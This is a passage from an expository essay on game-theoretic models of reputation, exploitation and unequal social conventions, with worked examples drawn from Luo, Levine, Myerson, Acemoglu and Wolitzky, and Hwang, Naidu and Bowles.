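Exploiters can also lose their position altogether. A shopkeeper may call the police, or a revolt may bring down a government. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Daniel Luo studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently.

The usual payoff guarantee depends on the long-lived player surviving a limited number of challenges, such as the six refusals that a racketeer with a 1% reputation may face. If each fight carries a 50% risk of prison, his chance of surviving all six is 1.6%. Greater patience doesn't help, because he can't collect future income once he is in prison.

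Luo gives a version of the chain-store game with no discounting at all, so the long-lived player is as patient as possible. The player gets 2 when an opponent yields, 1 for giving way to a challenge and 0 for fighting it, and collects the round's payoff only if the game continues. Suppose a racket survives each round with probability 99% if the shopkeeper pays, but only 1% if she refuses, whether the racketeer fights or gives way. If everyone pays, he can expect to collect

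2 × 0.99/0.01 = 198

in total before the racket ends.

In another equilibrium, he expects to collect about 2. The first shopkeeper refuses because she expects a normal racketeer to give way. Every later shopkeeper pays, whatever he did in the first round. He gives way because that brings him 0.01 × (1 + 198) = 1.99 on average, while fighting brings 0.01 × 198 = 1.98. Even a racketeer committed to fighting gets only 1.98, because the first refusal nearly always ends the racket.

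Two conditions together restore the Stackelberg payoff. The first is that fighting must leave the racketeer with enough to look forward to. Let *φ* be the chance that the racket survives a fight and *ε* the chance that it survives a concession. If a fight would make all later shopkeepers pay and a concession would make them all refuse, he prefers to fight when

198*φ* > *ε*/(1 − *ε*).

If he has a 1% chance of survival whether he fights or concedes, the left side is 1.98 and the right side is about 0.01, so he would rather fight. But if he has a 0.1% chance of survival after fighting and a 50% chance after conceding, the left side is 0.198 and the right side is 1, so he would rather concede.

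The second condition is that the equilibrium is Markov, meaning that shopkeepers who hold the same belief about the racketeer's type act the same way. Once he gives way, everyone knows he is the normal type, and nothing he does later can change that. Shopkeepers must then treat him the same in every later round, so he has no reason ever to fight, and they all refuse. Conceding is now worth only about 0.01 to him, so he would certainly fight the first refusal. The first shopkeeper therefore pays, and the racketeer gets the full 198.

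The restriction to Markov equilibria is a strong assumption. It rules out the bad equilibrium, in which shopkeepers pay a man they know to be normal even though the first shopkeeper refused him. But it also rules out the trigger strategies that let a firm known to be normal keep its customers by staying honest, so such a firm would lose its customers permanently.

### A regime that punishes dissent

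Luo applies the same result to a government facing a possible revolt in every round. A revolt succeeds if the share of dissidents who join exceeds the regime's strength, which varies slightly around an average. Each dissident estimates that strength with a small error. A dissident gets 1 for joining a revolt that succeeds, −*c* for joining one that fails, where *c* is the punishment, and 0 for staying home. Harsher punishments lower the government's payoff in every round it survives, even if nobody revolts, so it gives up more than the racketeer does to maintain its threat.

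When the errors are very small, a dissident on the verge of joining treats every possible turnout as equally likely. A revolt against a regime of strength θ then succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and joining is worthwhile when

(1 − θ) − θ*c* > 0, or θ < 1/(1 + *c*).

A punishment of 1 deters revolt if the regime's strength is above one half, and a punishment of 3 deters it if the regime's strength is above one quarter. Luo finds that when the regime's average strength is above the threshold for its best commitment, there is a unique Markov equilibrium in which it secures its Stackelberg payoff and almost certainly survives each round. If its average strength is below the threshold, it almost certainly falls in the first round. With a punishment of 3, a regime with an average strength of 0.26 could therefore survive while one with 0.24 falls.

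Patience makes such a regime harsher. Suppose mild punishment gives the government 1 per round and a 90% chance of surviving each round, while harsh punishment gives it 0.5 and a 99% chance. Mild punishment is better if the government cares mainly about the present, but harsh punishment is better once its discount factor δ exceeds about 0.91. Luo proves more generally that a more patient player never chooses a less aggressive commitment if aggression improves the player's chances of survival.

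This supports the claim that patient exploiters can last a long time, but it doesn't show that they outlast fair rulers. The government in the model can choose only how severely to punish. It can't treat people well enough to remove their reasons for revolting.

### A bad name that nobody has reason to repair

Two otherwise identical players can end up in different regimes because of something that happened long ago. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) models a firm that pays *c* to make an effort and gets 1 when a customer comes. Customers want to come only if the firm makes an effort. Everyone learns whether it did if a customer comes, but only with probability *π* if nobody comes.

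Most owners are normal, but some always make an effort and others never do. Ownership changes from time to time without customers noticing, though a change of type is rare. In the equilibria Levine finds, customers come only if the latest news about the firm is good.

A firm that makes an effort gives up *c* now and, if people learn about it, gets 1 − *c* in later rounds. If they learn about it with probability *p*, the effort is worthwhile when

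δ*p*(1 − *c*) > (1 − δ)*c*.

Let δ = 0.9, *c* = 0.6 and *π* = 0.1. A firm with a good name has customers, so *p* = 1. The left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.06, so the firm keeps making an effort. A firm with a bad name has no customers, so *p* = 0.1. The left side falls to 0.036, which is below the right side, so the firm makes no effort.

The first firm gets 0.4 in every round and the second gets nothing, although they have the same costs and patience. They differ only in whether the last committed owner was good or bad. With these values of *c* and *π*, the trap exists for any δ between 0.6 and about 0.94. Firms more patient than this work to recover a bad name, and less patient firms don't protect a good one.

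Other models had already shown that such traps can occur. Levine also proves that for some costs, including 0.6 in this example, the trap is the only equilibrium when changes of type are rare enough. For this result, he assumes that customers can't use the calendar to coordinate. Otherwise they and a disgraced firm could all expect a fresh start on a certain date, and that expectation would be self-fulfilling. He finds this implausible, though a well-publicised change of management might have a similar effect.

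The trap also disappears if the firm chooses its effort after learning whether a customer has come. A normal firm would then work hard for anyone who came, so customers would have good reason to come.

The trap is a form of withdrawal in which nobody is exploited, but it puts fair dealing at a disadvantage. A racketeer who seems weak isn't trapped in the same way, although Levine doesn't discuss such cases. Shopkeepers refuse him and others see how he responds, whereas an honest firm that loses its good name also loses its audience.

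### Good news and bad news

The kind of news customers receive also affects how much history matters. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm whose product quality lasts for some time and depends on past investments. The firm's reputation is the market's belief about that quality, so an investment can pay off long after the firm makes it.

When customers learn only from good news, such as a breakthrough that proves the product excellent, a firm with a good reputation gains little from another breakthrough, while one with a poor reputation gains a lot. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that firms then invest when their reputation is low and stop when it is high. There is only one equilibrium of this kind, and the firm's starting reputation eventually ceases to matter.

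If customers learn from bad news, such as an accident that exposes a defect, the incentives reverse. A respected firm invests because it has a lot to lose, while a firm with a poor reputation doesn't, because it has little to lose and can recover only slowly as time passes without an accident. Good and bad reputations therefore both tend to persist. There is a continuum of equilibria, which differ in how good a reputation must be before the firm invests to protect it.

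Levine notes that the bad-news case resembles his own model. Honest regimes that start with a good reputation should therefore last longest where scandals are the main source of information. A firm that starts with a bad reputation is more likely to recover where customers notice exceptional work.

### Supporters who can remove the ruler

Treating a ruler as a single player leaves out the people he needs to fight for him. In Myerson's main model, a ruler collects a steady income from an island and needs captains to help him defeat challengers who arrive at random times. The captains will fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

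One of Myerson's examples gives the ruler an income of 90 a year, which he discounts at 5% a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and each captain loses 5 by fighting. A ruler with *n* captains defeats a rival with *m* with probability

*n*^1.5/(*n*^1.5 + *m*^1.5).

A ruler whose rivals also have 30 captains needs to pay each of his own 2.5 a year. This takes 75 of his annual income of 90 and leaves him with expected future income worth 100 today. If he paid nobody and kept all the income until the next challenge, his expected income would be worth 360 today. Captains who could only abandon him in the next battle would therefore never believe his promises. But if they meet at court, hear of any broken promise and can depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating and can credibly recruit all 30.

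A ruler can thus rule the island harshly while reliably rewarding the people who keep him in power, and accepting a check on his power makes him stronger. Myerson regards tyrants who turned on their own courtiers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, as exceptions. Their early supporters must have misjudged them, since nobody would willingly fight for a man they expected to betray them. After Stalin's death, the Soviet party elite gained more secure privileges, which fits the model.

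Myerson argues that sharing income equally within the ruling group weakens an oligarchy. A monarch can recruit another captain for the lowest pay that will make him fight, but oligarchs must give a newcomer a full share, so they prefer a smaller group. In the example, each oligarchy has 18 members if all rivals are oligarchies, compared with 30 captains for each monarch. An oligarchy that expected to face monarchs with 30 captains would choose 22 members and win about 39% of its battles. It would last about eight years on average, compared with ten for a monarch facing the same rivals.

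The difference grows when challenges are rare. With the same numbers, if challengers arrive less than once every 20 years on average, the oligarchs always want their group to be smaller than their rivals' group, and its equilibrium size shrinks to zero.

None of this shows that fairness to the general population weakens a state. Peasants in the model pay a monarch the same amount as an oligarchy, so both regimes may exploit them equally. Myerson also points out that military competition has often pushed states to extend political rights, because they needed the loyalty of larger forces.

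### When elites accept equality before the law

Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask why a privileged group would agree to live under the same laws as everyone else. In their model, each person's effort benefits the whole society. People work because, if they didn't, others would stop cooperating with them and the state would punish them. Under elite domination, the state punishes only ordinary people, who therefore work harder than the elite.

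Members of the elite can gain by making themselves punishable, because the threat commits them to work harder. Suppose they are one fifth of the population, δ is 0.5, and one more unit of anyone's effort creates 1.8 units of benefit. If every member of the elite does one more unit of work, everyone's benefit rises by 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. Cooperation is now worth more, so ordinary people have more to lose by shirking and will work 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 units harder. This adds another 0.26 to everyone's benefit, which encourages still more work, and so on. The total gain is

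0.36/(1 − 0.72) = 1.29,

which exceeds the 1 unit of effort that each member of the elite gives up.

If an extra unit of effort creates only 1.5 units of benefit, the total is 0.75, and the elite prefers to keep its privileges. Harsh punishment can make the benefit this small, because it already makes ordinary people work so hard that further effort adds little. The elite then has less reason to encourage more effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that equality is less attractive to the elite, and elite domination more likely to persist, where the state can punish people severely.

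They suggest that the spread of iron weapons had this effect in ancient Athens by making ordinary citizens harder to coerce. A foreign threat can also favour equality by making everyone's effort more valuable. They interpret Japan's reforms after 1866 as a response to such a threat. These reforms disarmed the samurai and removed the legal inequality between classes. One weakness in the argument is that an elite that still controls the means of violence may be unable to commit itself to being punished. Disarming the samurai also addressed this problem.

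Ordinary people are better off under equality before the law than under elite domination, although the state threatens them just as severely. But everyone in this model is long-lived. Short-lived people wouldn't work harder to keep the benefits of future cooperation, so a ruler facing a series of them would lose this reason for accepting equality.

### Conventions under random shocks

Suppose landlords and tenants in a large population can choose between two contracts. The unequal one gives a tenant 1 and a landlord 6, and the equal one gives each 4. If a landlord and a tenant demand different contracts, they produce nothing. Each contract is a convention that people will follow as long as most others do, and the equal one has the larger total payoff.

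People usually make the demand that is best given what the other side is currently doing. If enough of them depart from a convention at about the same time, the other side's best response changes and everyone moves to the other convention. The convention that takes more departures to upset is stochastically stable, meaning that it prevails almost all the time when departures are very rare.

Stochastic stability concerns the very long run, and an unequal convention can last a long time before then. In 2001, Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated people who bargained over shares based on what they remembered of earlier encounters. When people carried visible but meaningless marks, the simulations could settle by chance into class-like norms, in which one group regularly took more than the other. Equal division was favored in the very long run, but with longer memories the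 unequal norms could last far too long for that to matter.

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) shows that a convention can be stochastically stable even if it is more unequal and less productive than the alternative. This can happen when the disadvantaged group is large and people depart from conventions deliberately.

### Why a large group can be at a disadvantage

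The first step is to find what share of a group must depart from a convention to overturn it. Under the unequal contract, a landlord gets 6 from each tenant who still accepts it. If a share *s* of tenants insists on the equal contract, offering that contract is better for the landlord when

4*s* > 6(1 − *s*),

so more than 60% of tenants must insist. The other shares in the table follow in the same way.

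| Change of convention | Who departs | Share needed | With 100 landlords and 100 tenants | With 100 landlords and 200 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal to equal | Tenants | 60% | 60 | 120 |
| Unequal to equal | Landlords | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Equal to unequal | Landlords | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| Equal to unequal | Tenants | 40% | 40 | 80 |

In the standard model, departures are mistakes, and everyone is equally likely to make them. The unequal convention can then end after only 20 mistakes, if they are all by landlords who offer the equal contract. Leaving the equal convention takes at least 40 mistakes, so it is stochastically stable for both population sizes. But this is an odd account of social change, because the rich end inequality through generous mistakes and the poor contribute nothing.

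Hwang and colleagues therefore assume that people mostly depart from a convention when their own group would gain from changing it. In the extreme case, only tenants defy the unequal convention and only landlords defy the equal one. With 100 people on each side, it takes 60 tenants to end the unequal convention and 80 landlords to bring it back, so the equal convention is still stable. With 200 tenants and 100 landlords, it takes 120 tenants to end the unequal convention but still only 80 landlords to bring it back, so the unequal convention is stable even though it produces less in total. The stable convention changes from equal to unequal at about 133 tenants.

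Group size matters because each person decides separately whether to defy the convention. If each tenant defies it with probability 20%, the chance that at least three out of five do so at the same time is about 6%. The chance that at least 30 out of 50 do so is less than one in a billion, although the required share is the same. The share of people who defy a convention varies less by chance in a large group, so a large group is less likely to depart from the convention together. Hwang and colleagues stress that this has nothing to do with free-riding, or with a large supply of workers driving down wages.

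### How deliberate the departures must be

A large subordinate group isn't enough by itself, since a few generous landlords could still upset the unequal convention. Hwang and colleagues measure how deliberate departures are with a number *ι*. If someone defies a convention in the group's interest with probability *ε*, a departure against the group's interest has probability *ε*^*ι*. In the example with 200 tenants, each generous landlord therefore counts as *ι* ordinary departures, and the unequal convention is stable only if

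20*ι* > 80, or *ι* > 4.

If deliberate defiance has a probability of 1%, a generous offer must then be rarer than one in 100 million.

In an experiment by Lim and Neary, people departed from their best response 20.85% of the time when that response led to the outcome they liked less, and 2.25% of the time when it led to the one they preferred. These figures correspond to an *ι* of about 2.4. The comparison is rough because the theory concerns much rarer departures, but it suggests that the unequal contract in the example is too harsh to be stable.

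For an unequal contract to be stable when the tenant class is large enough, *ι* must exceed the ratio of tenants' payoff under the equal contract to their payoff under the unequal one. A contract that gives tenants 2 and landlords 5 has a ratio of 2, so it could be stable at an *ι* of 2.4 even though it produces less in total than the equal contract. Deliberate defiance therefore explains the persistence of moderate inequality better than that of extreme inequality.

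Hwang and colleagues find that the result also holds on networks in which the poor deal mostly with people nearby and the elite has wider connections. Local dealings also affect the speed of change, because when everyone responds to the whole population, the expected wait for a change grows exponentially with the population's size. In the 2024 version, Hwang and colleagues apply the model to wages and find that a convention of low pay by powerful employers can withstand workers' defiance.

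### What carries over to one long-lived player

The landlords and tenants in this model resemble short-lived players because each responds to current conditions without planning ahead. The argument about group size therefore applies to a racketeer's victims if they defy him independently and can succeed only when a certain share refuse at once. Under those conditions, the racketeer is safer when he has more victims.

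The landlords' side of the model doesn't carry over to a single long-lived player. A class of 100 landlords changes a convention only when many of them happen to depart from it together, but a single player can change its behaviour whenever it likes. It can also anticipate defiance, punish the first people who resist or offer better terms to some of them. The model has no discount factor and no beliefs about types, so it can't show whether a patient exploiter would build a reputation or how long that reputation would last.

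The assumption that victims defy a regime independently also fits poorly when they can organise. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real acts of collective defiance are probably correlated. If a guild or union can get all its members to act together, it doesn't have to wait until enough of them happen to defy at the same time, so a larger membership doesn't make success less likely. The merchants who boycotted Bruges were more effective when more of them stayed away.
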